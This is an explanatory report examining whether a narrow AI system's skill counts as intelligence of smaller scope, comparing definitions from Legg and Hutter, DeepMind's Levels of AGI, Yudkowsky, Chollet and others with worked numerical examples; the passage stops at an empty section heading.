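# Whether Skill in a Narrow Domain Is Intelligence of a Smaller Scope

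## The claim and the systems it is about

An image classifier is a program that labels photographs with words such as "car" or "dog". Engineers build one by running a learning program over many photographs that people have already labelled, and a good classifier will then label new photographs correctly. It can't do anything else, such as play cards or answer a question about what cars are for. People disagree about whether such a program is intelligent. Some say it is a little intelligent, others that it is intelligent but only about pictures, and others that it isn't intelligent at all.

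"A little intelligent" and "intelligent within limits" are different claims. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), distinguishes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* between how general an intelligence is and how much of it there is. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, played chess well enough to beat the world champion but could do nothing else. A classifier might likewise be excellent at labelling and useless for other tasks.

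This report tests the scope view, which holds that a narrow system has the same sort of intelligence as a general system, but over a smaller scope. A narrow system is one that succeeds in a single domain or a few, and scope is the range of tasks and conditions over which a system succeeds. In its full form, the view places systems on one continuum, from a rule that a person could work out on paper up to the human brain.

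### Five systems

The simplest is the linear classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and decides by whether the sum passes a threshold. A textbook section, *Linear Regression and Classification*, works through one that predicts whether a person will like a holiday, given five yes-or-no facts written as 1 or 0. After training, the rule is roughly:

score = 2.3 × culture + 0.01 × flying − 9.1 × hot − 4.5 × music + 6.8 × nature + 0.01

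A score above zero means "likes it". A cool destination with culture, music and nature, and no flight, scores 4.61, which a formula converts to a probability of 0.99. The learner (the procedure that turns data into a trained model) set the weights by starting with random values and adjusting each one in whichever direction reduced the error, for 10,000 iterations. The trained model fits 15 of the 19 training examples well and gives probabilities around 0.5 for the other four, because no choice of weights fits all 19. Linear classifiers cannot learn some rules, however long they are trained, and the standard example is "one or the other but not both".

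Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data varies most, so that an item can be described by its position along a few of them instead of by a great many values. A grey image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, as Thinking in Uncertainty's *Computer vision fundamentals* points out, and most of them are redundant because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. That chapter tries PCA as a way to compress images of handwritten digits for a classifier, which then identifies the digit. Since PCA only supplies the shorter description, it's fair to question whether it recognises anything.

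An image network is a classifier made of many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between them. Without that step, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. During training, the early layers learn to respond to lines and blotches of colour, and later layers learn to combine those into corners and larger shapes. Training keeps whatever features (quantities computed from the input) help to lower the error. The network outputs a probability for each possible label.

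A large language model (LLM) is also a large neural network, but its first training task is to predict the next piece of a text. This task is broader than labelling photographs, because answering a question, translating a paragraph and writing a computer program are all ways of continuing a text.

The human brain is the only one of the five systems that nobody designed. Artificial neural networks took their name and some inspiration from it, but Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer warn in *Artificial Intelligence* that neither artificial neurons nor the connections between them are biologically realistic.

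The four artificial systems usually learn at one time and work at another. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to interpret the EU's AI Act, distinguish a building phase from a use phase and treat learning during use as optional. Ordinarily, training ends, the weights stop changing, and people then use the trained model, which is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. So "the classifier is intelligent" could be a claim about the fixed function or about the learner that produced it, and someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn may well accept the claim about the learner but reject it about the function. Brains don't divide into a learner and a fixed function in this way, because people keep learning while they work.

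The systems also learn from different kinds of data. Linear classifiers and most image networks learn from labelled data, in which each example comes with the right answer. A spam filter, for example, learns from e-mails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". PCA finds structure in data without labels. An LLM falls in between, because nobody labels its training text, but the next word in the text serves as the right answer for each prediction. The European Commission classifies this as self-supervised learning.

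### "Narrow AI" and "weak AI"

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built reading machines and speech recognisers, largely popularised the phrase "narrow AI". In a 1991 interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits, he described the idea well before he had the label. He spoke of programs that emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain", such as diagnosing a few illnesses or playing chess, and that "become idiots again" outside it. By August 2005 he had defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks, in a Forbes essay that Treder (2005) quotes in *Advanced Human Intelligence*. In his book *The Singularity Is Near*, published the next month, he wrote that the era of narrow AI was well under way. Goertzel (2007), who believed that he had picked up the term from one of Kurzweil's books, used it for systems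 that are "highly intelligent in some narrow domain".

Kurzweil's definition specifies a level of performance as well as a range of tasks, so a classifier that does its only job worse than a person wouldn't qualify. Later usage has mostly dropped the performance requirement. For example, the definition on LessWrong, a discussion forum, requires only that the system be limited to a relatively small domain such as chess or driving.

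Kurzweil used "strong AI" as the opposite of narrow AI, to mean a machine with the full range of human intelligence (The Kurzweil Library, *Long Live AI*, 2005). The philosopher John Searle had already given the term another meaning in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he contrasted it with "weak AI". In Searle's sense, weak AI is the modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, while strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things.

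Searle argued against strong AI by imagining himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He follows the rules so well that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does. The argument doesn't depend on how many tasks the program can do, so on Searle's account a program that could do any office job might still lack a mind. A creature with a mind would still be narrow if it had only one talent.

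Many writers still mix the two pairs of terms. Pavlidis, in *Computers versus Humans*, uses "narrow AI or weak AI" as names for the same single-problem engineering, and Emmert-Streib and colleagues write that strong AI has recently been rebranded as artificial general intelligence. A reader who treats the pairs as equivalent will take evidence that a system is narrow as evidence that its intelligence is fake, an inference the scope view rejects.

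### The argument

Set out in steps, the case for the scope view runs as follows.

1. Recognising patterns well enough to handle new cases is what intelligence consists in.
2. Linear classifiers, PCA, image networks, LLMs and brains all do this, and they differ in degree.
3. The main difference between narrow and general systems is scope.
4. Whatever has a property over a small scope still has that property.

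Therefore skill in a narrow domain is intelligence of a smaller scope.

The argument has no canonical statement. Its parts have different holders, and some of them would reject the rest.

Stephen Downes, who writes on learning and technology, is the plainest advocate of premise 1. In *Some Notes on Intelligence* (2024), a reply to the claim that learning one subject does little for reasoning in general, he concludes that "intelligence is the capacity to recognize". His example is a student who learns physics and then takes up engineering. Downes holds that recognizing the same numbers and functions is enough to help the student, without any separate higher-order skill such as "problem solving" carrying over.

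Other statements that sound like premise 1 are weaker. *Pattern Recognition Models*, a set of course notes, grants that pattern recognition, read broadly enough, can be found in every intelligent activity. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that recognition is the whole of intelligence, not just a part of it. The notes then narrow the term to assigning inputs to categories, and in that sense a linear classifier obviously qualifies. An argument that used the broad sense in premise 1 and the narrow one in premise 2 would prove nothing. Kurzweil doesn't quite hold premise 1 either. In the 1991 interview he attributed 80% to 90% of the brain to pattern recognition and skill acquisition, but his definition of intelligence also included abstract reasoning and solving problems in limited time.

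For premise 2, Downes is again the clearest source. He writes that if the mechanism of intelligence is simple pattern recognition, then humans are "no different in principle" from other pattern recognisers. He quotes a comparison with birds, planes and drones, which differ but all use the same aerodynamics. In a Kennesaw State University blog post, *Rethinking Human Intelligence In The Age Of AI*, the writer goes further and wonders whether a brain might be the same basic architecture as today's AI with more neurons and connections, but offers this as a musing, without evidence. Both writers have neural networks in mind. Extending the premise down to PCA and the holiday rule is a further step, and probably the hardest part to defend. Downes also concedes that most people probably disagree with him about the top end and side with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who holds that minds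 build models of the world and explain what they perceive.

Premise 3 has the widest support. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become steadily less narrow as its domains broadened. LessWrong treats generality as a matter of degree and places LLMs partway up because text is such a large domain. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments, and find no sharp break between narrow and general. But they deny that a classifier, a dolphin and a person can be ranked on a single scale, because there are very many kinds of goal and environment and no neutral way to weigh one against another. If they are right, the scope view's "one continuum" has to become a space with many dimensions,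 and "smaller scope" has a clear meaning only where one system can do everything another can, and more.

The best-known objection to premise 3 comes from Melanie Mitchell, whose *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists as its first fallacy the idea that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who repeated his brother's joke that this was like crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards the moon. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that kept breaking the supposed continuum. But the joke is about research progress, and two systems might differ only in scope even if perfecting the smaller one is a poor way to build the larger. Goertzel took almost this position in 2007, when he said that Deep Blue did its one thing "very intelligently" but denied that such programs were stepping stones to general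 AI. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) reports nothing resembling consensus on whether the boundary between narrow and general AI is continuous, with the older AGI community expecting qualitative differences and newer enthusiasts expecting deep networks to reach general intelligence step by step.

Premise 4 seems obvious for a property like wetness, since a field that is wet in one corner is wet there, but it fails for properties that require breadth. A shop that sells only socks, for example, is not a department store with a smaller range. Whether premise 4 applies to intelligence therefore depends on whether intelligence requires breadth, and definitions of intelligence differ on that. Searle would reject the argument before this point. He allows that understanding comes in degrees, and says that his own German is worse than his French, but he insists that the computer has no understanding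 at all, so there is none to restrict to a narrower scope.

### What "counts as" can mean

Two people can agree on everything a classifier does and still argue over whether it "counts as intelligent," because that phrase covers several questions.

One is about how people use the word "intelligent". People do call narrow systems intelligent, but usage shifts. Kurzweil complained in 1991 that every time the field mastered an area, people stopped calling it AI. Lawmakers can also try to settle usage. The European Commission accepts that some systems "infer in a narrow manner" but leaves them outside the legal definition of AI. These include systems that use linear or logistic regression to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* replies that the AI Act does cover logistic regression in other uses, such as helping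 to decide who is eligible for public benefits. The holiday rule is a case of logistic regression, but neither reading of the Act would show what the rule can do.

A different question is which concept of intelligence best explains and predicts what systems do. How people use the word does not settle this, and Emmert-Streib and colleagues find no definition that the field generally accepts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with what it calls the narrow and general dilemma. The dilemma is whether an agent that performs very well on a single problem is more intelligent than one that performs well on a wide range of them. A concept based on solving complex problems gives no clear answer. It also fits poorly with AI systems that do better on complex problems than on simple ones, a pattern one would hardly expect in a person. The scope view would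 be justified on this question if knowing a system's scope let people predict its successes and failures better than rival concepts do.

The last question, and the one with practical consequences, is what we may infer about a system after calling it intelligent. A person who is good at one mental task is often good at others, so when we call someone intelligent we expect broad ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this expectation doesn't transfer to machines. A high score on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming that an AI system has broad ability, and by the same reasoning one bizarre mistake doesn't show that it lacks it. Searle adds a warning about words borrowed from human life. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but he thinks nothing about thermostats follows from that. Someone who accepts the scope view can call the image classifier intelligent about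 photographs and still have no reason to expect that it can read a map.

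## Intelligence as success over a range of tasks

The scope view needs a definition of intelligence that doesn't require breadth, because otherwise a narrow system wouldn't count as intelligent at all. The definitions most favorable to this view treat intelligence as success in reaching goals and add up the successes. Whatever a narrow system can do then counts towards its intelligence, and the question becomes how much it counts.

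### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most precise definition of this kind is a formula by Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they compared ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and condensed what the definitions had in common into the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed mathematically.

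An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives signals and sends signals back, and an environment is whatever it exchanges them with. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if they are biased, an agent that kept count of the results could do better than that. Image classification fits the same frame, with a photograph as the observation, a label as the action and a reward for the right label.

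The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. The definition puts no limits on what goes on inside it.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
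- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop will print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
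- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Because there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. With these weights, an agent that favours simple explanations does better on average. The weights don't measure difficulty, since an environment can be very complex and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

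Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue qualitatively. Its V is very high in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other, so they conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. This learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments.

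A trained image classifier would presumably score no better than Deep Blue. An environment that produces realistic photographs needs a long program, so its weight in the score is tiny. Another environment could show the same photographs with the labels swapped, so that only the answer "dog" earns a reward for a picture of a car. A classifier with fixed parameters would never correct its mistakes there.

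A very low score does not support the scope view merely by being above zero. An agent acting at random also scores above zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, so the relevant measure is how far a score exceeds the random agent's. Legg and Hutter describe the random agent as the least intelligent of all agents that aren't trying to fail. This implies that Deep Blue ranks above it, but they don't derive that comparison from the formula, and an agent that did the same useless thing in every environment except one might well score lower than the random agent.

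They write that intelligence is much broader than doing well at a narrowly defined task. They point out that Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. But the formula doesn't set a minimum breadth that a system must have to count as intelligent.

### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Three invented agents score as follows.

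| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Like Deep Blue, the specialist in C does something complicated perfectly but scores poorly overall, with less than a third of the mediocre generalist's score. The specialist in A is just as narrow, yet it scores higher than the generalist.

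Both specialists score above zero and earn the same kind of points as the generalist, which supports the scope view. But the ranking depends on the weights. If all three environments were weighted equally, each specialist would score 0.33 and the generalist 0.5. A perfect specialist beats this generalist only when its one environment has more than half of the total weight, as A does here with 57%.

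The weights depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity. That number is the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other, and they expect it to be small for reasonable machines. But complexity is an exponent in the weights, so a shift of two bits multiplies or divides a weight by four. Such shifts are enough to give A a complexity of 3 and C a complexity of 1, which swaps the two specialists' scores. A reference machine could even have the rules of chess built in, making chess one of the simplest environments and giving Deep Blue a rather high score. That would be a perverse choice, but the formula doesn't exclude it, so the standard for a reasonable machine has to come from outside the formula.

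Some critics accept the sum but reject the grounds for its weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Another problem is that nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on building a usable test from the measure. Legg and Hutter had already replied that a definition needn't be a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no set of checks could confirm that a given sequence has none.

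I think the more serious limitation for the scope view is that a single sum makes Deep Blue slightly intelligent, whereas on the scope view it is intelligent within limits. The total doesn't show its mastery of chess, and a feeble agent with a few simple tricks could get the same score. To show that Deep Blue is very good at chess, one has to report V for that one environment separately from breadth.

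### Keeping skill and breadth apart

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, mostly adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. The paper rates both narrow and general systems from level 0 to level 5. Deep Blue is narrow at level 4, which means it performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's 3D shape from its amino acid sequence, is narrow at level 5 because it outperforms every human scientist. The ChatGPT of 2023 is general at level 1, roughly the level of an unskilled person on most tasks, although the paper rates language models of that time at level 2 for short essays.

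Readers can use this table without deciding whether Deep Blue or ChatGPT was more intelligent overall. It is also close to what the scope view requires, because both columns use the same performance scale.

The calculator is harder to fit in, because the table puts it at level 0, "No AI", although it beats everyone at arithmetic. If success at a task were all that mattered, it would be in the top row with AlphaFold. Following rules that someone wrote can't be the whole reason for excluding it, since the paper puts simple rule-based systems at level 1 and elsewhere insists on judging systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Neither axis measures the property that excludes the calculator. Anyone who defends the scope view by counting successes has to either accept that a calculator has narrow intelligence or say what it lacks.

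The general column also differs from the narrow one in more than breadth, because it includes what the paper calls metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues regard these as prerequisites for generality, so on their account a system could master many fixed tasks without qualifying as general.

The table's two columns also leave no room for intermediate cases. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this objection to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which proposes five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. The objection seems right about the table but a little unfair to the definition behind it, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower.

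Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, would reject five levels for the same reason that they reject one scale. Even the simplest thing that fits their definition will succeed in some environments, and no finite thing will succeed in all of them. People themselves would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. (A thermostat might fit the definition too, which some people would take as a refutation.)

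They argue against a single scale by considering a model that sorts all mental work into types of task, gives each type a weight, tests a system on every type and combines the results. The model may even mark a system down heavily for failing at something important. For any such Model X, they argue, there will be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. The same thing happened with the two specialists in the worked example, but this argument doesn't assume that the weights come from program length.

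Vision is their best case for intelligence without generality. Making out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered scene takes extremely complex processing and, they say, appears to show intelligence. Yet they see no good reason to think that vision and solving verbal puzzles are a single ability. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. On this view, a system that could see well and do nothing else would have intelligence of a limited kind, even without any general capacity.

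Agents can still be compared without a single scale. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. For example, an agent that earned 0.6 in A, 0.6 in B and 1 in C would outscore the C specialist overall under any such weights. None of the three agents in the table outperforms another in this way, which is why changing the weights could reorder them. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, builds a partial order of intelligent agents from their specialisation and the expansion of their scope. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard.

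### Breadth as a condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made breadth part of the definition of intelligence when he proposed in 2008 that it is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering events towards preferred outcomes that would be unlikely to come about by chance. In his example, a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches them both can build a dam and strengthen it with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, like the bee and the beaver, worked only in the domain its makers had built it for. Yudkowsky adds that if Kasparov had been free to do anything he liked, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue's skill at chess could not have prepared it for that.

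The word "efficient" excludes the opposite case, a process that works across many domains but inefficiently. Natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver, but it did so by running millions of real trials, and Yudkowsky treats it as the degenerate case of a designer with no intelligence at all.

It isn't entirely clear how strictly he requires breadth. He offers his phrase as both necessary and sufficient for intelligence, which would mean Deep Blue has none. But he also writes that every mind operates in some domain and that humans are much more cross-domain than bees, which makes breadth a matter of degree. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, his follow-up from the same year, he likewise prefers a quantitative measure to a verdict of "intelligent" or "not intelligent", though he admits that he may have to settle for a partial ordering. He still objects to measuring intelligence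 by chess alone, arguing that picking the opponent's queen off the board would be a creative solution in real life.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) gives a stricter version. It sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes an agent's worst result in each. An agent reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family. Under a similar rule with a threshold of 0.4 in each environment, the generalist in the worked example passes and both specialists fail, including the one with the highest total reward. Only the rule for combining the rewards has changed, so further testing of the agents can't settle whether breadth is a condition of intelligence or a measure of how much intelligence an agent has.

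One argument against requiring success over a range of tasks is that any threshold looks arbitrary. If a chess program learns draughts, then Go, then poker, there seems to be no point at which it becomes intelligent. But the lack of an exact threshold doesn't show that one skill is enough, just as a single grain of sand is not a heap even though there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes one.

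The argument for requiring breadth is stronger. A machine that combined a perfect bee and a perfect beaver could build both hives and dams, but it would never think of the honeycomb dam, because it would have two skills and no way of getting a third. The person in Yudkowsky's example probably impresses us because she learnt to build things by watching, rather than because of how many things she can build. If so, breadth is evidence of an ability to learn, and a definition that mentions learning directly, as the AI researcher François Chollet's does, would capture that ability better than a count of successes.

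Legg and Hutter's measure handles the bolted-together machine better than one might expect, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in. It has to work this out from its observations and rewards, so a high score across many environments requires adapting as well as stored skill. If the agent were told, a machine combining the specialists in A and C would score 0.625, more than anything in the table.

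I think it's better to treat breadth as a measure when describing systems. Anyone who knows the range of tasks a system succeeds at can apply their own threshold, but nobody can infer that range from the label "not intelligent". This is a reason to report scope, but someone who thinks "intelligence" implies breadth still needn't apply the word to Deep Blue.

### What counts as one task

Comparing intelligence by range of tasks assumes that we can say how wide a range is. A classifier that chooses among a thousand labels does one task if the task is to label a photograph, but a thousand if recognising dogs and recognising teapots are separate tasks. If the task is vision, which also includes judging where things are and how they are moving, the classifier does only a fraction of one task.

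An average score depends on how the tasks are divided. Suppose that a test gives equal weight to labelling photographs, playing chess and translating French, and that a classifier with 1,000 labels is perfect at the first and scores zero on the other two. Its average is 33%. If each label counts as a separate task, the same classifier passes 1,000 tasks out of 1,002 and scores 99.8%.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, doubt that there is a neutral way to count tasks. They consider a formal rule, on which two tasks differ if the mathematical description of one doesn't reduce to that of the other, and find several problems with it. Two theorists can describe the same task differently. Two descriptions can agree on every case seen so far and differ on the next. Different tasks can also share a description. For example, sorting photographs into cats and dogs and sorting X-rays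 into healthy and ill both formally consist of assigning one of two labels to a grid of numbers. To tell such tasks apart, we have to specify the context, and the number of contexts grows quickly. Even a mathematics exam draws on different skills depending on whether calculators are allowed.

Many tasks can also be miscounted as one. Barack and Jaegle point out that a suite of a hundred weighted tests is a single task, getting the highest total. They say the same of Legg and Hutter's sum over infinitely many environments. So even the most general test possible measures skill at one task. Similarly, predicting the next piece of text can be described as one task or as nearly all of them.

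Barack and Jaegle conclude from this that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks, and that it belongs to an agent together with its context, so there is no such thing as being intelligent in general. They imagine two tests of equal weight. One agent scores 1.0 on the first and 0 on the second, while another scores 0.5 on both. Someone who believes in a universal measure must call the two agents equally intelligent. Barack and Jaegle think the comparison has no answer until someone specifies how to combine the scores.

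This is a problem mostly for careless versions of the scope view. The best reply is to stop treating scope as a number. A claim about scope can instead name a fixed set of reference tasks, the conditions, the level of performance that counts as success and, if the results are to be totalled, the weights. Barack and Jaegle accept such comparisons. They allow that one agent in its context can be better than another at a particular task, or across a list of tasks with stated weights, and object only when someone presents the result as intelligence in general.

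Some systems can be compared in scope without counting tasks. If one system succeeds on every case that another does, and on more besides, its scope is wider however the cases are divided into tasks. A classifier that handles a thousand labels has a wider scope than one that handles five hundred of the same labels equally well, whether we call labelling one task or many. This leaves many pairs unranked, and which ones depends on the level of success required. If playing a legal game of chess is enough, an ordinary adult who knows the rules can do everything that Deep Blue can and much more. If success means beating a world champion, each can do something that the other can't.

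People still have to choose the reference tasks. Morris and colleagues concede that their framework leaves open which tasks should count towards generality and what proportion of them a system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to their work, finds that existing benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition, and proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that a general system should match. This replaces a list of tasks with a list of abilities, which people can also divide up in more than one way, and it takes human beings as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call this anthropocentric. A human standard does not undermine a claim about scope as long as the person making the claim states that standard.

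Morris and colleagues also recommend a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list every task a general system should manage. A tester can show that a system falls short by finding something that people can typically do and it can't. A system that keeps passing most of the new tasks counts as general for practical purposes, because its remaining failures will be too odd to matter. An image classifier would fail the first new task that wasn't about labelling photographs, and a combined set of specialist systems would fail once testers thought of a task its makers had not.

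## Intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks

A machine assembled from specialist programs fails on a new task because none of its parts can learn. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Chollet thinks a machine can have any amount of skill at a task without being intelligent.

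Chollet's argument starts from the way we judge people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learnt it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A machine's makers can instead give it the same skill by programming in the knowledge, as Deep Blue's did, or by supplying practically unlimited training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With enough stored cases, it could master any video game by this lookup alone.

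He thought deep learning in 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is:

intelligence over a scope = the average, over the tasks in that scope, of value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

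- Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. Chollet accepts that this is subjective.
- Skill is the performance of the program that the learner produces.
- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that is still missing when one has both the learner's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases.
- Priors, from 0 to 1, are the share of the solution that the learner contained before training.
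- Experience is the relevant information that the training data offered and the learner had not yet absorbed, added up over every step. A slow learner needs the same information several times, so its total can exceed 1.

The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a learner might go through. A course that never brings the learner to the required skill counts as zero in the average.

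Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is "true". A longer program that stored both old points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. If the shortest rule had also worked on the new points, the difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to the learner's score, however well it did.

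Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do, so his numbers also depend on the choice of machine or programming language. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) gives an example in which the missing part of a solution has complexity 1 and the whole solution has complexity 100, so the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every complexity is a million higher, the difficulty of the same task is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. Approximating the complexities doesn't help, because no computable function stays within a fixed distance of them.

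These objections rule out using the formula to measure intelligence, but they don't refute the idea behind it. Gurevich thinks the mathematics is inessential to Chollet's approach. He accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence and doubts only that intelligence as a whole reduces to it. He also put the definition to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet claims less than his critics sometimes suppose, since he allows that many definitions may be valid and offers his own as a useful guide for research.

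### Levels of generalisation

Chollet distinguishes systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. The lowest level is no generalisation. A noughts-and-crosses program that searches every possible game faces no uncertainty, and neither does a sorting program that has been proved correct. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system has never seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it, and in 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system did.

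"On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) describes extreme generalisation as the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. When it was published, people and possibly some other animals were the only examples. Even people have limits. They are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

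This definition partly supports the scope view. Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum that depends partly on scope, not as something a system either has or lacks. His formula works for a scope of any size, so a learner that could only learn to label photographs might still score highly over that scope. But the score would apply to the learner, not to the fixed network that training produces. Chollet calls that network a "non-intelligent output artifact" of the process that made it. He likewise calls a program that an engineer writes to solve one kind of IQ question "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof.

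Chollet's formula supports the idea of small-scope intelligence more than his text does. At one point he reserves the word "intelligence" for extreme generalisation. Elsewhere he writes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless that task is learning across a broad range of other tasks. A defender of the scope view can rely on the formula, but can't say without qualification that Chollet shares the view.

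### Two learners with the same accuracy

Suppose learners A and B each produce a model that labels 95% of new photographs correctly, but A needed 100 labelled images and B needed 10,000. If they started with the same knowledge, A is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A's intelligence score needn't be 100 times B's, because his measure of experience counts useful information instead of images. The formula might give the following results, using invented values and setting the task's value to 1.

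| Learner | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.0475 |
| A, already trained on other photographs | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.038 |

B has a lower generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fits 10,000 images probably needs less correction than the shortest rule that fits 100. B's score is also divided by more experience, so A comes out ten times as efficient. The last row shows that prior training can reverse this ranking. If A had already trained on millions of other photographs, it would have had most of the solution before seeing any of the 100 images, and it would score slightly below B. The number of labelled images alone doesn't tell us which learner is more intelligent.

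None of this distinguishes the two trained models. Each mislabels 5% of photographs, so they agree on the correct label for at least 90%. One may be more accurate on blurred pictures, but we would have to test the models to find out. If they gave the same label to every possible photograph, there would be no difference between them, even though one took a hundred times as many images to train.

So on Chollet's definition, an image classifier is not intelligent within a small scope, though the program that trained it might be. That program is usually less narrow than the classifier. It would learn to sort X-rays if it were given labelled X-rays instead of labelled photographs of animals.

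### PCA as a learner

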